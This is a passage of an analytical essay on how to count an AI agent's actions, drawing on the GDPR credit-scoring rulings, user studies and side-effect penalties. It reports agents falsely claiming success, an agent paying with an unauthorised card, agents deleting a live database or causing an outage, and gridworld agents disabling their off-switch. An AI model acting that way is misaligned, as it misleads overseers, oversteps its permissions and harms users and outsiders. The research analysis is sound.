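Whether the purchase counts as one action also depends on how the agent uses the site. Many agents click through web pages as a person would. Such an agent selects the personal card with one click and confirms the purchase with another, and even Anscombe would count those as two actions. The earlier attempt to pay from the company's account is a separate action on any view.

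Davidson's prowler is in roughly the same position as the card issuer. The man who flips the switch doesn't know that he has alerted anyone, but the prowler notices. If we count effects on anyone, rather than only those the man notices, then alerting the prowler is one of his actions, and possibly the most important one that evening.

The two cases differ in what the one acting was trying to do. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, points out that someone can intentionally flip a switch, and thereby alert a burglar, without intentionally alerting the burglar. For Anscombe, it makes no sense to ask for a person's reason for doing something if they can truthfully reply "I did not know I was doing that". The man at the switch can say this about alerting the burglar, and the user can say it about charging the card. But it would be a poor excuse for the agent's maker, because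 the agent selected the personal card and used it to complete the purchase. Whether or not software has intentions, the charge was part of how the agent carried out its task, not an accident.

### Evidence on what users miss

It is hard to measure how often agents do things their users don't see, because the obvious method is to ask the users, who can't report what they didn't see. Three studies from 2026 approach the problem in different ways.

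Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about agents that edit files and run commands on their computers. Of the survey respondents, 62.6 per cent doubted what agents claimed to be doing, but 73.0 per cent believed that they fully understood their agents' behaviour. These answers may be compatible, because people mostly based their understanding on what they could see. Among respondents, 73.9 per cent reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0 per cent checked its reasoning trace, logs or sequence of steps. One interviewee, whose agent starts other agents to help it, said of that part of the work that "you can't really perceive that".

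People can doubt an agent that reports accurately, so their doubt isn't evidence that it has done anything unseen. The researchers also relied on volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be over-represented. But someone who only wants a flight would probably see less of what an agent does than these participants, who work with software for a living and can read a log.

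The survey also shows that users don't always inspect what is open to inspection. Among the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 57.9 per cent wanted a lasting record or audit log of what the agent had done. However, 42.1 per cent sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or faced with too much of it. A longer log would in principle let users see more of the agent's actions, but it might lead them to notice fewer.

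In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions in which developers used coding agents, drawn from 1,639 software projects. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates as poorly supported, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 per cent to be genuine. In 22.58 per cent of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

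An episode counted only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. This is close to the strictest reading of "perceivable", with the added requirement that the user complain. The rule is sensible for a study of friction between people and agents, because without it the language model tended to flag behaviour that the developer had no problem with. But it leaves out cases where developers silently rejected the agent's work or fixed the code themselves. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some kinds of episode more than others, because developers tend to object aloud when an agent breaks an instruction but may quietly repair a small coding error.

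The rule also excludes anything the developer didn't notice. A coding session like the flight booking would not be in the data, because the user read "All set" and had no reason to object. The 22.58 per cent therefore covers only the false reports that somebody caught. The study does not estimate how many went undetected, and its method could not have produced an estimate.

Some developers work alongside an agent in a code editor, and others hand it larger tasks through a command line. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per developer message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. Command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes per message, or developers who had delegated more may have noticed fewer of them. The logs fit either explanation. But when agents damaged a system, the damage reached something outside the project in 7.82 per cent of command-line cases, compared with 1.60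 per cent of editor cases.

Users sometimes miss what an agent does because they prefer not to look. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) draws on the code of twelve open-source projects, most of them AI companions or assistants, and on interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One of the women connected her companion to an email account so that it could write to pen pals. Forwarding the messages herself would have been easier, but she wanted the companion to have a correspondence that she would not need to read. She found the set-up exhausting, and the companion used the account only a few times, but its messages went to real people.

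The interview did not establish whether she later read any of the letters. If she didn't, the strictest reading implies that the companion's letters were not actions, because its owner was discreet enough to leave them unread. They would still count as open to inspection if she could get into the mailbox. The pen pals they were written for could read them either way. This is one woman's account, so it shows that such a case can arise but not how common it is.

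The code that Feng and colleagues examined includes another case, an assistant called Sentient that can tidy its records while the user is away. It merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes updates its picture of the user. Its replies may then change, and the user notices the difference but has seen nothing that would explain it.

A companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat writes diary entries about the times it chose not to message its user, and Feng and colleagues found no code that feeds those entries back to the model. A diary that nobody reads and that changes nothing can reasonably be left off a list of actions, but its lack of effects is enough to exclude it, so no further condition about perception is needed. The researchers read the code without running it, so both cases concern what the software is set up to do.

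### Whether unseen effects most need counting

An obvious objection to requiring perceivability is that unseen effects most need to be counted. A user who sees the charge on their card can cancel the flight, ask the company for the money or tell the agent never to do it again. A user who doesn't see it may have no way of finding out except a record of the agent's actions, and a definition that excludes unseen effects would leave the charge out of that record.

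Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected more serious examples in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which analyses 695 incidents from two public databases of harm and controversy involving AI. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a business founder's live database, and the founder found out only afterwards. In the same year Amazon's Kiro agent, which was supposed to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent.

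A defender of the condition can reply that "perceivable" need not mean "perceived by the user". Amazon's customers noticed the outage, the pen pals received their letters and the card issuer recorded the charge. These effects were unseen only by the person who had set the agent to work, and in some cases only at first. The reply is right for these cases, and it rules out the strictest of the four readings.

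Some effects on outsiders may go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues used databases of publicly reported incidents, so somebody had noticed every case in them. The databases are good evidence that effects on outsiders can be severe, but they can't show how many go unnoticed. The patients who got slightly worse advice might never appear in such a database.

The reply could cover those patients too if an effect counted as perceivable whenever any investigator could detect it with enough data. But an investigator is not somebody the agent affected, so "perceivable" would then mean only that evidence of the effect exists somewhere. It would no longer exclude any consequential effect that a person could have put on the list. There is still a good reason to keep guesswork out of an agent's record, but requiring evidence for each entry would do that. This rule would limit what people may write down,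 without implying that the agent did nothing when the evidence is missing.

Feng and colleagues suggest a better use for perception in a principle they call "protective visibility". Under it, users need not review a companion's diaries or other writings about itself, but they should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves and actions with consequences beyond the relationship, such as public posts, purchases and messages to other people. An action's consequences therefore determine whether the user must be able to see it.

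Paying with the personal card was a purchase, so under this principle the user should have been able to see it. If the agent hid it, the agent is at fault. The strictest reading of "perceivable" wrongly excludes the charge from the list because the agent didn't mention it.

Protective visibility gives only the user the right to inspect, so it would not protect a pen pal who received a cruel letter from an AI companion whose owner had decided not to look.

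### How agency law treats third parties

Agency law has long covered people who act for others out of their sight, such as an employee who orders supplies for a firm. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, which describes an agent as having "power to affect the principal's legal relations". The principal is the person for whom the agent acts. The *Restatement* adds that these relationships usually involve third parties, with whom the agent deals. This description does not require the principal to see what the agent does.

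If a human assistant had booked the flight, the traveller could owe the airline the fare without knowing that the purchase had gone through. This could be true even if the traveller had privately told the assistant not to use the card, as long as something the traveller had said or done led the airline to reasonably believe that the assistant had permission. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The traveller might then have a separate claim against the assistant for disobeying instructions, but the airline could keep the fare.

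Desai and Riedl think these rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. They argue that software is not an agent in the legal sense and that treating it as one could make it easier for companies to escape responsibility. But they also find that computer science's theory of agents focuses on the user and leaves out third parties, and they think agency law can help identify what is missing.

In one of their examples, the reverse of the flight booking, the customer saw the chatbot's message but the airline's employees may not have. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could get a discount, which the airline later refused to give. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected the argument. The customer had relied on the message, and the airline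 was responsible for it whether or not any employee had seen it.

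## A credit score sent to a bank but not to the borrower

When a bank refuses a loan, it may be relying on a credit score that another company's software calculated and the applicant has never seen. The applicant knows about the refusal but has had no dealings with that software. Courts applying European data protection law have had to settle whether calculating the score only prepares for the bank's decision or is already a decision about the applicant.

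The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

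Article 22 therefore applies to decisions based on their effect on a person, regardless of how complicated the program is or whether anyone can watch it work. It could apply to a one-line rule that rejects every loan applicant under 25, but it would not apply to a huge model that sorts holiday photographs.

Companies may still make such decisions, but only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

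### The refused loan

The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that tells its business customers how creditworthy people are. Its score is the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have.

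A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score to her only because she asked. It described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

SCHUFA also argued that it only sent information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article.

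The Court of Justice held that Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court considered the word broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The Court spent little time on the automation condition because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data.

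The Court considered whether SCHUFA had automated the score, not whether the lender had automated the refusal. Even if a loan officer read the score and wrote the refusal by hand, SCHUFA's earlier calculation of the score could still be a solely automated decision.

For the condition about effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". It concluded that the score affects the applicant significantly, and that producing it is itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. In the Court's formal answer, the test is whether the recipient "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

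The Court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the only decision, OQ could not demand the reasons from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She might be able to demand them from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22.

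Under the ruling, the law prohibits scoring of this kind unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to check whether German law provides one. They doubted that it does, because the German rules cover the use of a score but not its calculation.

### What the ruling counts

Under the boundary-based definition, SCHUFA's system acts when it sends the score. Under the computation-based definition, it acts when it calculates the score, even if it never sends the result. The Court's approach matches neither definition, because it counts the calculation only where the score goes to someone who relies on it heavily. The legal status of SCHUFA's internal calculation therefore depends on what someone else does with the result.

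Serafini and colleagues hold that a classifier has not acted if its result goes to no one, so calculating the score would not count as an action. Sending the score to a loan officer could be an informative action, but only if its effect is "directly relevant" to people, and the score affects the borrower only through the bank.

The Court's test does not require the effect to be direct. If banks almost always follow the score, it does not matter that a bank stands between SCHUFA and the borrower. This test seems better than one based on directness, because it explains why an intermediary matters only in some cases. But it would also include the satellite controller, which the 2021 definition leaves out, since a television picture depends on the satellite's orbit at least as reliably as a loan depends on a score.

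The test also doesn't depend on whether the borrower knows about the score. The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if the person affected never invokes it. The article therefore protects even someone who never learns that a score exists, at least in theory.

The user and the outsider are in the opposite positions from those in the flight booking. The software's user is the bank, which sees the score, and the outsider is the borrower, who doesn't. Under one of the four readings of "perceivable", which covers what the user notices now, the score would count only because the bank noticed it, regardless of its effect on the borrower.

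### Scores that nobody sends, ignores or follows

Varying the facts shows how much depends on the bank.

| What happens to the score | Computation-based | Boundary-based | Effects-based | Article 22 after SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA calculates it but never sends it | action | no | no | no decision |
| The bank receives it and ignores it | action | action | no effect on the borrower | unclear if the bank usually follows scores |
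| The bank receives it and follows it | action | action | action | decision |

If SCHUFA calculated OQ's score and no lender ever asked for it, the ruling would give no reason to call the score a decision, because nobody would have relied on it. The GDPR would still apply to the calculation, because it covers the processing of personal data in general. SCHUFA would need a lawful basis for the calculation, and OQ could ask what data SCHUFA held.

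A bank might request the stored score a year later and refuse a loan because of it. The calculation would then become a decision, although the calculation itself hadn't changed. SCHUFA can log the calculation on the day it runs and add later that a bank relied on it, just as someone can record a shot at noon and add at midnight that it killed a person.

A score that the bank receives and ignores is harder to classify. Say SCHUFA sends a low score, but the loan officer knows that OQ has just inherited a house and grants the loan anyway, so the score makes no difference to her. The finding from Wiesbaden was about what banks do in almost all cases, which allows for exceptions like this one. If the test is what banks generally do, SCHUFA made a decision about OQ that had no effect, but if the test is what happens to each applicant, it made no decision.

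The Court did not need to choose between these readings, because the lender had refused the loan. The reading based on general practice is easier to apply, since SCHUFA has to know whether it needs a legal basis before it calculates a score, when nobody can yet know what a particular loan officer will do.

Another bank might order scores only for its files and decide on salary alone. SCHUFA would then have made no decision on either reading, even though it did the same thing it does for every other bank. SCHUFA could fairly complain that its legal position depends on how its customers behave. But it sells scores to companies deciding whether to sign contracts with people, so it should expect them to use the scores, and it could ask how much weight they give them.

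A score that the bank follows is the straightforward case, and the Court's wording covers good scores too. A bank that draws strongly on a high score to grant a loan is establishing a contract, so an applicant who gets a loan this way within seconds has also been the subject of a decision, though they have little reason to wonder how it was made.

A bank could also refuse applicants automatically whenever SCHUFA has no score for them. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, however much the missing score harmed the applicant, because it would have calculated nothing. The bank's automatic refusal would still be a decision, and in this case the bank could explain it fully.

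### The right to an explanation

If calculating a score is a decision, the person scored can ask how the company reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set out what kind of answer they can expect.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a customer, CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When Dun & Bradstreet later had to explain the assessment, it gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

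The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The score CK received showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. Apparently, the company had not shown her the score it used to refuse her the contract. Being able to check a record is of little use if the company can supply a different record from the one it acted on.

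The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If Dun & Bradstreet had used a different profile for the operator, CK was entitled to see that profile and to have the difference explained.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had thought CK needed at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

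The Court of Justice was more concerned that she understand the answer. It held that a company cannot meet its duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, a company might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

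A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Under the two rulings, effects determine whether Article 22 applies, and the company must then explain the calculation that led to them. The Court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand why the company made it. The same approach would work for an AI agent's log. An investigator could use effects to choose which events to look into, then examine the reasoning that led to them.

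### The AI Act and outputs that can influence an environment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also mentions effects, but in a much weaker way. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which "can influence physical or virtual environments". In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission said this phrase emphasises that AI systems are not passive. It gave a robot arm as an example of a physical object that a system can influence, and included digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems among virtual environments.

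Because of the word "can", an AI system doesn't have to influence anything on a given day. A program that calculates a score but never sends it may still be an AI system, although the calculation would not be a decision under Article 22. A change in a data flow is enough influence, even if it doesn't matter to a person, so this part of the Act is close to the boundary-based definition.

Almost any useful program can influence a virtual environment, so this condition excludes very little. Most exclusions come from the requirement that the system infer how to produce its outputs. The Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of established statistical methods, such as logistic regression, from the definition as basic data processing. Lenders have long used logistic regression to calculate credit scores. A score calculated that way might not come from an "AI system", but its calculation could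 still be a decision under Article 22, which does not depend on the technique used.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in the EU with its original wording, but a change is under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would have begun with the situations in which companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of with people's right not to be subject to them. It would also have clarified that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

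The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has moved back towards the existing text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that seemed to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), appears to keep the "right not to be subject" wording. However, its preamble still includes the point that a company may automate a decision that a human could make, which might make it easier for lenders to justify automated refusals.

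The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament also has a position, expected in February 2027. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that any line could still change before then. Both the Commission's proposal and the May draft keep the phrase about legal or similarly significant effects, so neither would remove the test that the Court applied to SCHUFA. The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced Article 22 with four new articles, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

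### Legal duties and the meaning of "significant"

The SCHUFA ruling assigns duties, and the Court had reasons for reading "decision" broadly that would be irrelevant to a theory of action. The Court interprets EU law by its purpose as well as its wording, and a broad reading closed a gap in borrowers' protection. That is a good reason to make SCHUFA explain its scores, but it isn't evidence that a calculation is something a program does. If banks had known exactly how SCHUFA calculated its scores, the argument about the gap would have been much weaker, even though SCHUFA's computers would have performed the same calculations.

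The duties also fall on companies, not on software. SCHUFA has to explain the score, so the Court did not have to consider whether its software had acted.

The Court did not provide a general test for "significantly" either. It inferred a significant effect on the borrower from the banks' heavy reliance on the score, but how closely a bank follows a score is separate from how much its decision matters to the applicant. A researcher could measure reliance by counting how many applicants with low scores still get loans, but that count would not show how much a refusal affects them. An online shop might rely completely on a score to choose which customers to offer free delivery, yet few people would call the effect on its customers significant.

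The Court could assume that being refused a loan affects a person significantly, because the GDPR's preamble gives refused credit as an example. It is less obvious that losing a phone contract worth 10 euros a month affected CK significantly. The questions before the Court were about what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her, and it did not examine this point.

"Significant" is therefore about as unsettled as "relevant" in the 2021 definition. Courts can use a vague word because they apply it to one dispute at a time, after the event, with the facts available. An engineer who has to list an agent's actions before anyone has used it has none of those advantages.

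## Agents penalised for side effects, and which effects to count

A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used this example to show a weakness of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. They could penalise broken vases, but then they would need similar rules for scratched furniture, bumped people and every other accident they could think of.

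Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects, the changes an agent causes that are not part of its assigned goal. Like the effects-based definition, such a penalty needs a rule for which changes count, because the robot pushes air aside and stirs up dust whichever route it takes. The 2021 definition could leave "relevant" undefined, but a robot that learns from numbers needs a rule it can calculate.

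### Reward minus change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of such a penalty. For each step, the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(n; b)

Here s is the current state of the world, a is the agent's action, and r(s, a) is the reward for the task. The next state is n, and b is a baseline state. The function d(n; b) measures how far n is from b, and the number β sets how large the penalty for that distance is.

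With a suitable β, the robot walks round the vase because the detour takes only a little more time. It would still break eggs to make an omelette, because there is no other way to earn the reward. The penalty doesn't distinguish intended effects from side effects, so the broken eggs also count as a change, and the reward has to outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

The baseline matters as much as the measure of distance. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but then the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away first.

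Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose its task is to save a vase that is about to fall off the belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward for the rescue and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

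A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised once for lifting the vase and has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the calculation must also include predictions of later steps.

Either inaction baseline would count the effect of the robot that steadies a ladder, which a comparison of before and after misses. But neither can penalise an agent for doing nothing, so a mortgage agent that let an application deadline pass would receive no penalty. The stepwise version also depends on what doing nothing would lead to. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill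 is compared with a crash.

### Three measures of change

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) is about systems much more powerful than a household robot. Their agent maximises U = u − μR, where u is its success at the task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on impact. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on.

They describe the world by a long list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think a very capable AI would require millions or billions of these. If w is a possible world, V(w) is the list of values those facts take in it. One version of their penalty is

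R = the maximum, over all w, of |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|

X means that the AI was switched on, ¬X means that it wasn't, and P(V(w) | X) is the probability of that list of values if the AI was switched on. R is therefore the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one list, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, concerns what the agent could still bring about. Let reach(n; x) be the agent's chance of ever getting from state n to state x if it tries its best. If N is the number of possible states, then

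d(n; b) = (1/N) · Σ max(reach(b; x) − reach(n; x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and the "max" means that gains don't offset losses. A discounted version also counts it as a loss if a state takes longer to reach. An older measure asked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases cost no more than breaking one.

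Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

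Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The agent receives r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where λ is a weight. Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and dividing by it stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

This method penalises gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as much as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

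### A vase, six squares and some dust

Suppose a room has six squares in two rows of three. The robot starts at the top left, its goal is the top right, and the vase stands between them. The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour along the bottom row takes four moves and leaves it intact. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, so without a penalty for side effects it prefers the direct route, which earns 8 points, to the detour, which earns 6.

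Suppose the designers record only where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The three penalties for breaking the vase are then as follows:

- For Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the robot's own position has to be left out, because the robot moves only if it is switched on. Without the robot the vase certainly survives, and on the direct route it certainly breaks, so R = 1. With μ = 5, the penalty is 5.
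- For relative reachability, there are 11 states: five squares where the robot can stand while the vase is whole, and six once it is broken. Breaking the vase puts the first five out of reach, so d = 5/11. With β = 11, the penalty is again 5.
- For attainable utility, take three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it at any time: a whole vase, a broken vase, and standing at the bottom left. Breaking the vase rules out only the first, so the Penalty is 1 and the Scale is 3. With λ = 15, the robot once more loses 5 points.

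The detour costs nothing extra on any of the measures, so the robot now prefers it by 6 points to 3.

Suppose the designers also record a layer of dust on each of the four empty squares. The robot disturbs the dust when it enters a square and can't put it back. The direct route disturbs one dusty square, and the detour disturbs all four. There are now 72 states, of which 36 remain reachable after the direct route but only 11 after the detour. For attainable utility, the designers add four goals, one for leaving each dusty square untouched.

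| Penalty | Direct route, no dust recorded | Detour, no dust recorded | Direct route, dust recorded | Detour, dust recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Armstrong and Levinstein | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | −3.3 |
| Attainable utility | 3 | 6 | 3.4 | −5.4 |

When the record includes dust, all three penalties lead the robot to break the vase. Under the first measure, disturbing any dust already brings the maximum penalty, so breaking the vase adds nothing. Under the other two, disturbing a patch of dust adds about as much to the penalty as breaking a vase, and the detour disturbs more dust.

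### What the experiments found

These older experiments also used small grids. Krakovna and colleagues tried each baseline with several measures of distance. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. With the inaction baseline, many versions rescued the vase and then put it back. In another grid, a box blocked the way, and the agent could push it aside or into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Agents penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline pushed it into the corner whichever baseline they used. Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all three faults when combined with stepwise inaction.

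Turner and colleagues used five grids to compare their method, attainable utility, with relative reachability and an ordinary learning agent. The ordinary agent caused the side effect in three grids. Relative reachability failed in two, because the agent disabled its off-switch in one and put the rescued vase back in the other. Attainable utility succeeded in all five if the agent could plan several steps ahead, but a version that couldn't plan also disabled the off-switch.

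Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also have passed all five tests if it had used their baseline and penalised gains, so their success doesn't show that auxiliary goals are better than states. More surprisingly, five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. There, a single random goal was enough for the agent to do its task and avoid many side effects.

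All these researchers listed the agent's actions before measuring any effects. In Turner's first grids, the agent could move up, down, left or right, or do nothing, and each counted as an action even if the agent only bumped into a wall. A penalty on side effects therefore works with a boundary-based definition of action.

### All changes, or only those people care about

The dust example shows that if designers count every change, trivial ones dominate the measure. But to count only the changes people care about, designers must first specify what those are, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, accepts that a meaningful measure of impact depends on which changes matter to humans.

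The grid experiments don't show how to avoid choosing which effects to count, because the designers made that choice when they decided what to put in the grids. The grids contained crates, vases, belts and people, but no air or dust. Turner's auxiliary goals were random, but they could only concern what was in the grid.

Armstrong and Levinstein go furthest towards measuring impact without relying on human values. Their list includes the rotation of Io, which nobody needs to care about, only to catch an AI that is rearranging the solar system. The designers still have to leave out facts tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption. The method is meant to prevent catastrophes, and an agent could do a good deal of ordinary damage without affecting anything on the list. For example, it could break the vase without changing the air pressure in Dhaka or share prices in Shanghai.

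They also suggest measuring impact by whether anyone could later detect that the AI had been switched on. Their example is a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record and so probably had very little impact. This measure resembles the requirement that effects be perceivable, and both would miss a robbery that mattered a great deal to the Londoner but left no record.

Relative reachability treats all states as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback. This would solve the dust problem by bringing human values back in. Even with weights, the undiscounted version misses any harm that wears off. For example, parents would want a robot waking their baby to count as a side effect, but the baby will fall asleep again, so no state becomes unreachable.

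Turner and colleagues speculate that a few auxiliary goals related to the task would work well outside the grids. For example, an agent that had learned to handle vases and to clean would be penalised for breaking a vase or making a mess. By choosing such goals, the designers decide which effects matter. But they don't have to say how much a vase is worth, or whether breaking it would be good or bad, because the agent is penalised for any change in what it can do with vases. The designers therefore have to specify much less than a full account of human values, and I think none of the three methods saves them more work than this.

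*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models that check for safety, so somebody still has to decide what the overseers look for.

### Asking people to rate the effects

Asking people how much an action matters may be easier than deriving it from a formula. In *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, Spielberg and Azaria (2021) propose, but do not build, a model trained on people's ratings of potential harm. An agent would use it to ask permission only for actions rated above some threshold. They accept that the model might rate putting detergent in the laundry as harmful as putting it in a salad. The agent would then ask an unnecessary question, but the model wouldn't need to understand laundry.

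Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, collected ratings of what people do on their phones. They held workshops with 12 experts and arrived at 10 general categories of impact, divided into 35 specific ones. The categories include effects on the user and on other people, whether the user can undo an action, and whether anyone can check that it worked. For instance, someone who turns off a garden's watering system by phone might not learn that the command failed until the water bill arrives.

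They then asked 15 people to record operations they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Trained annotators rated the impact of 209 of these operations. They rated 26.8 per cent as minimal, meaning they would let an agent do the operation without asking, 49.3 per cent as moderate, meaning they would want to confirm it, and 23.9 per cent as significant, meaning they would want to do it themselves. In samples from two existing collections of phone tasks, only 7.80 and 1.86 per cent of tasks had at least moderate impact, because most involved browsing and searching.

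These ratings measure how willing people are to delegate an operation, which isn't quite the same as how much it changes. The first two annotators agreed on the level of impact 95.0 per cent of the time, but they agreed on reversibility only 55.5 per cent of the time. The best of the five language models tested matched the human rating in 58.37 per cent of cases, while a program that always answered "moderate" would have scored 49.3 per cent. These are old models, but one of their mistakes is still instructive. GPT-4 rated clearing the history of an empty calculator as significant, apparently because it involved deleting something.

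The dust problem also arises here. Almost anything a person does on a phone leaves data that may affect what they see later, and even opening an app can change future recommendations. The researchers mostly set such effects aside and rated the active, visible ones. This choice of which effects to count was reasonable for a first attempt, but it excludes many that the user never sees.

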